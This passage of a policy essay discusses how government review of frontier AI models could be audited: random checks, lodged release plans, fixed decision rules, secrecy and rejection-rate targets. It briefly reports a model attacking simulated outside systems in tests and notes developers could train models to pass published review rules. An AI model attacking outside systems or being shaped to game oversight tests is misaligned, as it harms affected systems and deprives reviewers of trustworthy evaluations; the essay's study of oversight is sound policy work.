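Random checks would also give developers some reason to stop avoiding review. With a one-in-four chance of a check and a 90% detection rate, a developer that bypasses Body B with a flawed model has a 22.5% chance of getting caught. Fixing the flaw first is then cheaper only if getting caught adds a loss of more than about 3.4 times the repair cost. For a model that goes through review, the threshold is one-ninth of the repair cost. Checking a quarter of models is therefore a weak deterrent unless the penalty for avoidance is large.

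The checks could start without a new law, because testers can buy access to a released closed model or download an open one. Testers would have less access than in a proper review and would probably miss more problems. The checks would also come too late for open weights that people had already downloaded.

Inspectors should choose at random, so that their findings can be used to estimate how common problems are. The FDA chooses which ethics boards to inspect partly by their past findings and workload, and it found problems serious enough for official action in 4% of inspections. The Office for Human Research Protections found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections, according to GAO. The Office's figure also counts lesser breaches, and its inspection teams were larger and read 30 to 50 studies, while the FDA's read up to three. Neither percentage estimates how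 many of the country's boards have problems. The Office inspected fewer than 1% of its boards a year and was somewhat reassured to find no major systemic problems. GAO replied that the Office might have found few problems because it inspected so few boards.

Officials could also send a random sample of approved models to a second team, which would help expose a reviewer that can't find danger. The July FRONTIER Act would provide a suitable power by letting the Commerce Department order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. It doesn't require any of these assessments to be chosen at random.

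### Release plans lodged before review

To count the changes that review causes, evaluators need to know what the developer would have released without it. The developer could file its release plan with a trusted official before testing begins. The plan would list the exact version of the model, its safeguards, its first users, its launch date and any flaws the developer already intended to fix.

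Suppose a plan gives March 1 as the launch date and lists two flaws awaiting repair. Testers find three flaws, one of them already on the list. The developer fixes all four and launches on March 11. The review can be credited with at most the two repairs that weren't in the plan and ten days of delay. Without the plan, a reviewer might claim credit for three repairs, while the developer might deny that the review led to any.

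The public already has something like a lodged plan for GPT-5.6. When OpenAI began its limited preview, Altman wrote in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress that the preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on" at the government's request. That makes it fairly clear what the government changed. No comparable statement about Astra distinguishes OpenAI's own caution from its fear of officials.

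A plan filed just before testing comes too late to show most of the changes developers make because they expect review. Developers could instead file a first version when training ends and log later changes with the reasons. A reason written down at the time, such as an engineer's note that "the testers will catch this", is better evidence than an executive's memory of it months later.

Developers could abuse the system, however. A developer could file a reckless plan and then "improve" it to look cooperative or, if it disliked review, list every conceivable flaw as already due for repair. Internal emails and test schedules would help an auditor catch the cruder attempts.

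### Decision rules fixed before the results

A body that is unwilling to act would find it harder to explain why a bad result was tolerable if it had already written down which results it would object to.

British testers found that the Astra model attacked simulated outside systems in 12% of runs with one set of instructions and in 0.4% with another. Under a rule to object above 5%, a reviewer would object based on the first figure but not the second. Requiring reviewers to choose the relevant condition beforehand would prevent them from picking the more convenient one later.

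Fixed rules would mainly expose a reviewer's unwillingness to object. If results crossed the threshold five times and the reviewer objected once, the other four cases would need an explanation. The rules would not help if the reviewer's tests failed to detect the danger.

Review rules can't anticipate every danger, so reviewers would need permission to depart from them, provided they give written reasons. Developers might train their models to pass a published rule. A reviewer could prevent this by depositing the rule with an inspector general and publishing it after the decision.

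The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary an incentive not to publish testing methods. Before issuing an emergency order against a model, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods that the Secretary had already published, and include the results. This requirement would not apply if the Secretary had published none. A later version could fix this by setting a deadline for publishing them.

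The next table sets these steps against the three causes of non-use.

| | Deterrence | Cases never arrive | Reviewer cannot or will not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of planned releases | Hints, from dropped projects | Yes | No |
| Random checks of unreviewed models | No | Shows whether they are dangerous | No |
| Lodged release plans | Partly, if lodged early | No | No |
| Decision rules fixed in advance | No | No | Unwillingness |
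| Random second reviews | No | No | Inability |

### Secrecy, trade secrets and small numbers

De Mooy argues that secrecy should protect technical findings, but not the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or how it ended. This is a reply to officials who may object that even basic figures would help an enemy. American export rules have long worked this way. They published the encryption key length that brought a product under control, while the government's methods of assessing the product stayed classified. The surveillance court, whose work is at least as sensitive, also publishes yearly counts.

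The objection is stronger for a single restricted model, because spies can learn from news of the restriction which model is worth stealing. But customers notice when a model disappears, and journalists reported both of June's interventions within about a day. Delaying publication of the reasons by a few months would probably remove most of the remaining risk.

Developers have a stronger case for keeping unreleased plans private, because a register of next year's models would be useful to competitors. The official who maintains the register could keep each entry confidential until release and publish only totals for abandoned projects. The redaction rules in the FRONTIER Act are a reasonable template for the rest. A developer could remove trade secrets from a public report, but would have to describe and justify what it removed and give the government the full version. State or federal officials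 could challenge an overbroad redaction in an audit report.

Publishing only totals does little to hide developers' identities when there are so few developers. If officials review 20 models in a year, each of De Mooy's five outcomes will contain four models on average. Statistical offices often withhold counts that small to protect people's identities, which would leave most of the table blank. It would be better to give up anonymity for released models. The FDA already publishes refusal letters that name the company and the drug, and a frontier developer has a weaker claim to anonymity than a patient does. Dropped models are harder to handle, because a company might stop reporting them honestly if each one became a news story. Officials could combine several years' figures for these models, although the evidence would then take longer to arrive.

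### When the rejection rate becomes a target

Better records could also make review worse if politicians reward the wrong figure. Suppose Congress decides that Body A's rejection rate of 1.8% is too low and expects 10%. Only 2 of every 100 models Body A receives are dangerous, and it already stops 1.8 of them, so to reach 10% it would have to reject at least 8 safe models in every 100. If review were voluntary, the developers of those models might stop submitting them, and Body A would start to resemble Body B.

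A target for low rejection rates or quick decisions would instead push reviewers toward approval, as the FDA's deadlines may have done. Counting flaws instead of rejections wouldn't solve the problem, because testers could report one flaw as five.

The July FRONTIER Act could create both kinds of pressure. A private auditor could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. A cautious auditor would therefore have reason to list every weakness it could think of. But developers would choose and pay their auditors, and Sexton warns that badly designed auditors could become rubber stamps for the industry. It is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger, and this might differ between auditors.

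Tests with planted flaws are harder to game when they also include harmless models, because a reviewer who rejects everything will get the harmless ones wrong. Congress could tie licences and budgets to results on such tests and still publish rejection rates for information. The organisers would have to keep changing the planted flaws, or reviewers would learn to find those and neglect others.
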